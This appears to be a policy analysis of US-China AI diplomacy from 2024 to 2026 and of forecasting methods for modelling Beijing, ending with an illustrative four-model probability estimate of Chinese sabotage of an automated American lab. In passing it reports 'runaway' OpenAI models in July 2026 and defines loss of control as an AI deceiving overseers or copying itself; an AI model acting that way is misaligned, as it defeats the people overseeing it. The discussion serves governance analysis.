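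In Singer's account, the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more critical of the American side. It says technical expertise was "sorely lacking" at the talks and blames reliance on generalists for the channel's collapse after the American election. If both governments sent generalists, the make-up of the Chinese delegation is weaker evidence of Beijing's motives than Singer suggests.

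In May that year, China attended a second AI summit, in Seoul, but did not sign the ministers' statement, which called for work on thresholds for severe risks. In September it declined to endorse a non-binding blueprint on military AI that the United States and about 60 other countries supported.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed that AI should not make such decisions on its own. As of mid-2026, Asia Society considered it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

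Both sides gave up very little in the Lima statement, since neither had said it wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear strike. The statement also did not rule out many other uses of AI, such as detecting incoming missiles or advising commanders. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that he wants the governments to turn the statement's principle into detailed rules for assessing and controlling risks.

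### Paris and the Chinese plan of 2025

At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and cautioned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI. The declaration contained little about catastrophic risks and no binding limits, so China gave up almost nothing by signing. Still, anyone who treats China's refusals in 2024 as evidence of bad faith should judge the American refusal in Paris by the same standard.

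Chinese institutions also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the summit. This network of laboratories and research institutes represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes, but it has no power to regulate companies.

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese government also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the conference, three days after Washington published a plan for winning the AI race. The Chinese plan called for safety testing, shared standards, a central role for the UN, and help for developing countries to build AI infrastructure and skills. These proposals would give China more influence over the rules and open markets to its companies. They could also reduce some risks, and many developing countries would welcome them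 whatever Beijing's motive.

The two governments held no formal talks on AI risks between Geneva and September 2026. Geopolitechs describes the returning Trump administration as lukewarm about restarting them and says AI negotiations were mostly about chips.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, began with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had also agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Washington issued no matching announcement, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had talked about the plan on television.

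Geopolitechs quotes American interviews with Trump and Bessent. Bessent wanted a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump said he wanted some guardrails, but found it "a little hard" to propose them "when we are competing with each other".

Chinese experts were more enthusiastic but set conditions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and favoured narrow projects, including exchanges on how to evaluate models and a way to communicate about AI incidents. She worried, among other things, that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong, of a Fudan University centre on AI governance, insisted on reciprocity and said China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk assessments or technology reviews that the United States had designed alone.

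Cai's condition is relevant to the inspections that American writers imagine. If an American agency examined Chinese models under American rules, many Chinese officials would probably see it as an intelligence operation or a new trade barrier. American officials would surely object if a Chinese agency examined American models under Chinese rules.

### New York and Washington in September

Bessent had said talks could begin within four to eight weeks. They began about four months later, on 20 September, when he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, mentions AI in a single sentence at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Ministry of Commerce as saying the AI dialogue took place under the trade consultation mechanism.

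The Chinese Foreign Ministry had been in charge in Geneva. The move to trade officials could mean that Beijing wanted to link AI safety to chips. But Asia Society offers a simpler explanation from the American side, that the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations Trump had already assigned to Bessent.

The two presidents met at the White House on 24 September. In *‘Always under human control’*, Stan (2026) compares the Chinese account of their conversation with a post Trump had written hours earlier. According to Beijing, Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue, jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. By the same account, Trump replied that they should "strengthen cooperation on AI". In the post, however, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also."

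This is a small case of mirror-imaging by Trump, or at least a convenient assumption. Xi was about to ask for more joint work on AI risks. Trump was partly right, though, because Beijing had not offered to slow its own development.

On 25 and 26 September, the governments announced that they had established a dialogue on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the State Council wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed on the new name. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that China "respects" the name.

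On 26 September, reporters asked Trump about cooperating with China on AI. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, quotes him as saying, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He also said that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He was refusing to share technology or slow down, and his administration had just agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. Still, his remarks would have given Chinese officials reason to doubt how much he cared about either.

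Chinese state media made more of the result. In a programme published on 5 October, China Central Television called the channel a major breakthrough and described it as regular and institutionalised. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, said on the programme that he understood the channel was already running. To show why the channel was needed, the programme mainly cited American accidents, including an AI-assisted intelligence report that wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. It also interviewed a son of Robert Kennedy, who said his father's last lesson from the Cuban missile crisis was the importance of putting yourself in the other country's place.

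Six weeks later the channel looked less substantial. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what kind of incident they would report or what should happen after a warning. Bessent expected the November talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither topic. By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for those talks.

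### The Shenzhen meeting in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability. In Xinhua's Russian-language account, Xi says the two countries should prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Trump told the summit that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, though EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also mentioned harmful elements that needed careful management.

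The next day Bessent announced something more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". But in the same interview he also spoke of "major military actions" and a "major military operation". The first phrase would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the others might cover only the decision to begin a campaign.

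Either version would extend the Lima statement beyond nuclear weapons. But the Chinese ministry's account, as EconoTimes describes it, includes no specific safety mechanism, and Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Nine months earlier, China and the United States had both declined to endorse a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain. They may have changed their minds, or they may prefer a vague promise to each other over a text that other countries helped to write.

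Trump went further than Bessent on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to a Chinese translation by Sputnik. A day earlier he had argued against global rules. A bilateral deal would not contradict that position, but nobody has published any joint rules.

The accounts make it hard to say which government was keener to cooperate, and an analyst who read only one government's statements would get the wrong impression of both. In May, Beijing announced a dialogue that Washington had not formally confirmed. In November, Bessent described a military promise in more detail than the Chinese ministry did. Chinese summaries of the meetings made Trump sound more cooperative than he did in public.

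### Which forecasts fit the record

The table separates the four levels of commitment and applies the same standard to both countries.

| Willingness | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To talk | Yes, in 2024 and 2026 | Yes, but it let the talks lapse in 2025 |
| To make statements | Often: Bletchley, Lima and Paris, but not Seoul | Often: Bletchley, Seoul and Lima, but not Paris |
| To accept constraints | In words, on nuclear decisions | The same, plus Bessent's wider military promise |
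| To accept verification | Not observed | Not observed |

Beijing has agreed to talks and statements on AI, contrary to the forecast that it would refuse. The forecast remains untested for binding limits on advanced models, because neither government has publicly proposed such limits to the other. Kimmel's nuclear analogy gives some reason to expect that Beijing would refuse them, but it is not direct evidence.

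The record can't yet show whether Beijing would cheat. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the Chinese military was breaking the Lima promise, and would find it hard to tell whether the Pentagon was. Neither government can break a promise to report incidents until both have agreed which incidents count. The 2015 cyber pledge is a reason to write clearer promises, though it is one case in a different field.

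The idea that China would trade cooperation on safety for access to chips fits the Geneva talks fairly well and the events of 2026 less well. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Three days later, Xi was still calling for coordination on AI risks. Beijing could have reacted more strongly, as it did in 2022, when it suspended talks on climate change and several military and law enforcement matters after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Beijing does not seem to require relief from export controls before it will talk, though it may require relief before it makes major concessions.

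Nobody has seen Beijing bargain out of fear. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to resume talks, soon after Anthropic's Mythos had worried experts in both countries, but trade relations were also improving and could explain the timing. China has offered nothing like the concessions in "AI 2027", but this is weak evidence against the scenario, because the fictional general secretary makes his offer only when he believes his government might fall.

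### American reluctance

"AI 2027" has so far done better at predicting Washington. In the story, American leaders turn down the Chinese offer because they are winning, and Trump gave the same reason in September for refusing to combine efforts. Unlike in the story, Xi had not offered a pause, but Trump's remark still makes the fictional refusal more believable.

Trump's reasoning is also a problem for Anthropic's argument that a large American lead would make engagement on safety more likely to succeed. He concluded from the lead that the United States had no need to cooperate: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A scenario in which an American lead produces an agreement has to explain why the United States would want one, as well as why China would.

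Trump's advisers have taken different positions. Bessent argued that keeping humans in charge of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and he negotiated the dialogue while defending tighter chip controls. Anyone in Beijing trying to predict American behaviour would face the familiar problem of whether to believe the leader's remarks, the negotiator's assurances or the government's actions.

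### Missing institutions on both sides

Governments may fail to agree even when their leaders want to. Asia Society calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that officials who understand advanced models lack power, and those with power often can't evaluate the models.

In China, several ministries, the internet regulator, the security services and the military each have an interest in AI. Technical work happens at places such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the institutes in the AI Safety and Development Association. No Chinese body yet has clear authority to judge whether an advanced model is too dangerous to release.

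The United States has a similar gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the government's largest group of experts in testing advanced models, but it can't stop a release, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. An executive order in June created a voluntary, classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, under which companies may submit a model up to 30 days before release.

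Many scenarios move straight from an agreement between leaders to inspections of data centres, skipping the work in between. Asia Society expects any substantive arrangement to take at least one to two years of work and to start with narrow topics such as cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. If AI research speeds up as fast as many scenarios assume, the two governments could fail to reach a deal in time even though both wanted one, and an outsider might conclude that Beijing had never been serious.

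Kimmel's small survey suggests that experienced negotiators expect little from AI talks with China. He asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people from unofficial dialogues on AI safety, to rate 12 topics from one to five for value and feasibility. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel recruited many of the 13 through his own contacts, and the officials were all American, so the survey doesn't show what Chinese negotiators would accept. The difference between the groups does show that an author's view of Beijing may depend on which kind of American expert the author knows.

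### Relief from controls or fear of AI

Sceptics think Beijing talks about safety to get other things. After the May summit, *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), judged that China wanted to extend the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. Kimmel reports a suspicion among American hawks that drawn-out talks suit Beijing because they delay any change. He adds that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting, such as looking responsible.

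Sceptics can cite an interview that China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, gave at the end of September. ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) quotes his call to "jointly install guardrails and brakes". He also warned that "technological decoupling" would create risks, and praised the Chinese open model that had helped stop OpenAI's runaway models in July. On his account, the United States would become safer by opening its market and technology to China.

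There is also evidence of real concern. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic found the results similar to his company's. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in February 2026. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. The *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion followed in November. Most of these people do not negotiate for China, but few gain anything obvious by inventing the danger. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, but Cai works at the centre that published this, so the two sources are not independent.

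The readings are compatible. A Chinese official could fear that terrorists will misuse AI and also want more Nvidia chips, just as Bessent could want both safeguards and an American lead. Some of the disagreement is hard to see because the two sides use the same words. When Xi proposes to prevent "misuse and abuse" of AI, an American may think of terrorists, while the minister of state security may think of American agencies using Mythos against China.

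Talks and statements are weak evidence of whether Beijing is mainly concerned about risk or mainly wants relief, because a government with either motive would agree to them. In an example with invented numbers, an analyst starts by considering the two motives equally likely. If a government concerned about risk would accept an incident channel 95% of the time, and one that wants relief would accept it 90% of the time, news of the channel raises the probability that Beijing is mainly concerned about risk only from 50% to about 51%. If the chances of accepting inspections were 30% and 5%, news of inspections would raise it from 50% to about 86%. Almost everything the two governments agreed on between 2023 and 2026 resembles the incident channel.

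## Ways to model Beijing with less projection

Three years of AI diplomacy have revealed little about Beijing's motives, so scenario writers still have to guess. The obvious approach, imagining being Xi Jinping and asking what he would do, may not help much. *Role Thinking* tested this approach by asking 27 naval postgraduate students, whom it counted as experts, and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour to predict decisions in nine conflicts by thinking about how each party would see the situation. The experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, compared with 28% for guessing.

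Other novices then played the people in the same conflicts and dealt with each other directly. Their group decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. Role players have to respond to moves they did not expect instead of imagining every reply themselves.

### Who should play Beijing

Expertise in strategy does not seem to make up for the lack of interaction. Green (2017) collected forecasts of eight conflicts from 23 game theorists, who were right 31% of the time, while students using their own judgement scored 32%. In an earlier thesis, Green (2003) found that experts beat chance when they compared a conflict systematically with similar past cases, but that student role players still did best.

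These experiments don't show whether China specialists or Chinese citizens would play Beijing better than other people. They compared methods and levels of expertise, not nationalities, and the naval students were not specialists on the parties in each conflict. Armstrong (2001) advises in *Role Playing* that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. That is sensible for a wargame about China, since a specialist should at least know which officials would take part in a decision and what they have said before, but the case for it rests more on common sense than on measured results.

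A game's briefing may affect the outcome as much as the choice of players. The briefing for RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise assumed that Beijing was committed to a race, and even a retired Chinese diplomat playing Beijing would have had to accept that. An organiser could test the briefing's effect by running the same game twice, once with a Beijing that urgently wants AGI and once with a Beijing that mainly wants AI in factories. If the Chinese team attacks only in the first game, the result is better evidence of the briefing's effect than of how China would act.

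### Red teams, competing hypotheses and Chinese sources

Red-team analysis assigns people to challenge a plan or forecast. A former member of US Central Command's red team writes in War on the Rocks that the job meant auditing the planners' own thinking as well as thinking like the enemy. For a scenario about China, a red team could check what Chinese evidence supports each of the seven assumptions about Beijing. American commanders adopted red teams after planning failures in Iraq, but The Forge, an Australian defence site, reports that the US Army removed designated red-team posts from its divisions in September 2025.

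There is little proof that such methods improve forecasts. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found little systematic evaluation of the agencies' techniques. Notes on that report list some discouraging experiments. In one, appointing a devil's advocate did not necessarily make people reconsider their views. In two others, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. However, Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson point out that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline possible futures, not to predict.

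Researchers have tested one technique, Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), more carefully. An analyst using it

1. lists every plausible hypothesis across the top of a table and the evidence down the side
2. rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis
3. sets aside evidence that fits all of them equally well
4. ranks the hypotheses by how little evidence counts against them

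The five-year plan's call to explore 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") is weak evidence that Beijing is racing to AGI, because a government that only wanted useful general-purpose software could have written the same thing. Beijing has so far not pooled its scarce chips in a national project, which is more informative because it is hard to reconcile with an all-out race.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, randomly assigning them either to learn and use it or to work as they liked. Each analyst estimated the probability that a detained person belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given the tribes' relative sizes and 12 clues. On average, the ACH group's estimates were wrong by 26 percentage points and the other group's by 21, a difference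 that could easily be chance. Random answers would have been wrong by 33. ACH helped analysts recognise which clues were informative, but this did not make their answers more accurate. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written work from the trial and found that most of the ACH group had not followed the rule of counting only the evidence against a hypothesis.

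Simple arithmetic worked better. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's answers to add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. Averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers brought the total reduction in error to 61%, and most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three analysts.

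Unlike the tribe problem, forecasts about Beijing have no answer that researchers can calculate. Averaging also removes only the errors that people do not share. If ten Americans all assume that Xi cannot tolerate second place, their average forecast will reflect that assumption, so it is better to ask three people who disagree about China than ten who agree.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial of checking Chinese-language sources, but individual cases show how much it can matter. One translation of Xi's April 2025 speech, for example, added the word "decisive". The check should also cover who wrote the text, for whom and with what authority. It will not settle every question, because even fluent readers can disagree about a phrase that matters to every scenario. In June 2026 Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, wrote that China's strategic documents "do not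 explicitly employ the concept of AGI" (in a Tsinghua collection, Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). The five-year plan had come out three months earlier, so he presumably read its wording as "general-purpose AI", while Zilan Qian thinks it means AGI.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Chinese and American specialists have also worked through hypothetical crises together. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. Participants in a Track II dialogue are scholars and former officials who have no authority to make agreements for their governments. The group had met 14 times by February 2026.

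Several participants explained their methods at a public Brookings event, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). In the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said this mattered because either country might cut corners on safety if it believed the other did not understand the dangers. The memos gave each team some evidence of what the other understood.

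Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed crisis games for the group. She put Americans and Chinese on the same teams and wrote the accidents so that either country's system could have been at fault. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider found that she could tell from the differences between the scenarios what each side considered most dangerous. An American author could do something similar with little effort by asking a Chinese colleague to write the opening of a scenario before seeing the American version.

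These games reveal much less about deliberate sabotage. Schneider chose accidents that neither side wanted, and said the aim was to find ways to avoid the most dangerous futures, not to predict what would happen. Mixed teams also make it hard to tell whether Chinese players would have chosen differently on their own.

The dialogue's main publications are glossaries. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) reports that the Chinese team proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and that the two had jointly interpreted 25. Each side publishes its own definitions so that readers can compare them. Brookings (2024) stresses that the American definitions are not official. It defines "loss of control" as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because the system can deceive them or copy itself.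 CISS (2026) reports that the two teams were still clarifying terms related to loss of control when they met in Munich in February 2026.

The participants may have influenced their governments too. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, from April 2024, says both teams had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle in Lima that November. The timing is consistent with influence, but both governments could have reached such an uncontroversial position without the dialogue.

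### What the Chinese participants can say

At the public event, the Chinese participants disagreed about AGI. Lu, speaking only for himself, did not think current methods would lead to it. Xiao Qian of CISS said some Chinese scientists strongly believed AGI was coming soon and that the debate in China was fierce. Her colleague Dong Ting traced Chinese caution partly to a philosophical tradition that sees knowledge as endless accumulation, and partly to investors who expect start-ups to make money quickly. The explanation about investors is easier to check. An American who relied on the one about philosophy could stereotype Beijing as guided by ancient ideas, even though a Chinese scholar offered that explanation.

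They can also depart somewhat from official language. Beijing says it does not seek an AI arms race. In the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian repeats this but adds that neither country is willing to appear weak in military AI, and that both want changes that favour them. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out that Beijing had not published a clear agenda for the official talks it had agreed to.

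The dialogue is less informative about military plans. When a journalist asked at the event how the two countries' approaches to military AI differed, nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one in the dialogue could speak for either side's military, and that the United States had published policies on military AI while the group was still waiting for Chinese ones. The Chinese team includes two retired senior colonels who once worked at the National Defense University and several people who prefer not to be named, so its members may know more than they can say. Xiao writes that researchers need to be able to take part without fear of political trouble or difficulty travelling later, which suggests that such fears exist.

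American participants have secrets as well. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that such talks could disclose AI capabilities that governments want to keep secret. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, an American member of the dialogue, says it is valuable partly because it gives governments "total deniability". Scenario writers can therefore treat the Chinese participants' views as good evidence of what well-informed people in China find plausible, but not of what the Ministry of State Security would do.

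### A forecast with four models of Beijing

When the evidence does not favour one picture of Beijing, an author can use several and give each a weight. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends adding probability forecasts to methods such as red teaming and scenario planning. In the example below, credible reports appear that an American laboratory has automated its AI research. The question is whether Chinese state agencies will attempt serious sabotage of the laboratory within a year. Spying and minor hacking do not count.

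| Model of Beijing | Weight | Chance of sabotage | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believer in a race: leaders think the first country to reach AGI will dominate | 0.25 | 0.30 | 7.5% |
| Diffusion-first developer: leaders care most about using AI in the economy and expect to catch up | 0.40 | 0.03 | 1.2% |
| Security-first party: leaders mainly fear threats to Party rule and Chinese networks | 0.20 | 0.15 | 3.0% |
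| Competing bureaucracies: agencies disagree and no clear policy emerges | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75% |

The contributions add up to about 12%. The first model alone would give 30%, and the second alone would give 3%.

All these numbers are invented, but the weights have some basis. The diffusion-first model gets the most weight because it fits the AI+ plan and what visitors heard in Chinese laboratories. Lu also describes a Chinese path that spreads AI through industry and government without betting everything on the most advanced models. The race model has support from some founders and military writers, but Xi's public speeches show little sign of it. The state security minister's warnings about American AI models fit the security-first model, and the confusion over open AI models in the summer of 2026 fits the last one.

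The weights must add up to one, but people who judge each model separately often give them all too much weight, as the British analysts did. An author might start with 0.35, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.25, which add up to 1.40. Mandel and colleagues' adjustment subtracts 0.10 from each, which gives the weights in the table. Without this adjustment, the forecast would have been about 18%.

The weights should also reflect Beijing's thinking after it learns the news from America, because the news could change minds there. If half the weight on the diffusion-first model moved to the race model, the forecast would again rise to about 18%.

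### Evidence that would shift the weights

Useful evidence is much more likely under one model than under the others.

| Evidence after the American report | Model it favours | Another possible explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing orders companies to pool their chips in one secure project | Believer in a race | Officials fear losing access to foreign chips |
| AI+ targets stay in place and companies keep using their chips commercially | Diffusion-first developer | A secret project exists elsewhere |
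| Agencies restrict foreign models and rush to protect Chinese networks | Security-first party | Leaders expect retaliation for an attack they are planning |
| Ministries issue conflicting rules for months | Competing bureaucracies | Leaders have decided to wait |

Suppose the first of these happens. An author might put the probability of Beijing giving such an order at 0.40 under the race model, 0.05 under the diffusion-first model, 0.15 under the security-first model and 0.05 under the last. Multiplying each probability by the model's weight gives 0.10, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.0075, which add up to 0.1575. Dividing each result by that total gives new weights of about 0.63, 0.13, 0.19 and 0.05. The forecast probability of sabotage then rises from 12% to about 23%.

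If companies are still using their chips commercially months later, the forecast should fall. If that evidence has probabilities of 0.30, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80 under the four models, the forecast drops from 12% to about 8%. Another speech by Xi about keeping AI under human control would hardly change the forecast, because he could give that speech under any of the four models.

### Objections to the forecast

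The most serious objection is that invented numbers can look precise. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, notes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of a military crisis caused by AI. Sun Chenghao, replying to her from the Chinese side of the dialogue, calls the probability "incalculable" because there is too little data on real failures of military AI. The probability of AI sabotage is hard to estimate for the same reason, and the four-model forecast does not solve the problem. If the chance of sabotage under the race model were 10%, the total would be about 7%, and if it were 50%, the total would be about 17%. An author should therefore give a range and explain what drives it. In the four-model forecast, the race model supplies 60% of the total despite having only a quarter of the weight, so better evidence about that model would help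 most.

A writer who gives no probabilities avoids false precision, but still has to decide whether China attacks in the story. If it does, readers may take the attack as the most likely outcome. Stating that the author gives it roughly a one-in-eight chance would prevent that.

Specialists also have blind spots, like the respected scholar who misjudged India's new government in 1998. Some China specialists know a great deal about the Party but little about AI. According to China-US Focus, most participants in Track II talks on AI come from foreign policy and the military, with few technical experts or company representatives. If such a group set the weights, it might overlook how quickly a technical surprise could change Chinese officials' minds. Engineers might wrongly assume that officials would understand the surprise the way engineers do. An author could ask each group for its weights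 before it hears the other's views, and publish the disagreement along with the average.

Finally, planners may be right to prepare for the worst case even if it is unlikely. Suppose serious sabotage would cost the United States $50 billion, and $2 billion of extra security would halve the chance of it. If that chance is 12%, the security saves an expected $3 billion and is worth buying. If it is 30%, the security saves $7.5 billion, and the planner would make the same choice. The security would cost more than it saved only if the chance were below 8%.

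The difference between 12% and 30% matters more for policies that do harm if no attack is coming. For example, Washington might break off AI talks or preemptively disable Chinese hackers' networks. Either could make Beijing more hostile, and a first strike on the networks could start the conflict it was meant to prevent. A planner can use the worst case to decide how many guards and backup systems a laboratory needs, but should have a much better reason than one frightening model of Beijing to recommend that the United States strike first.
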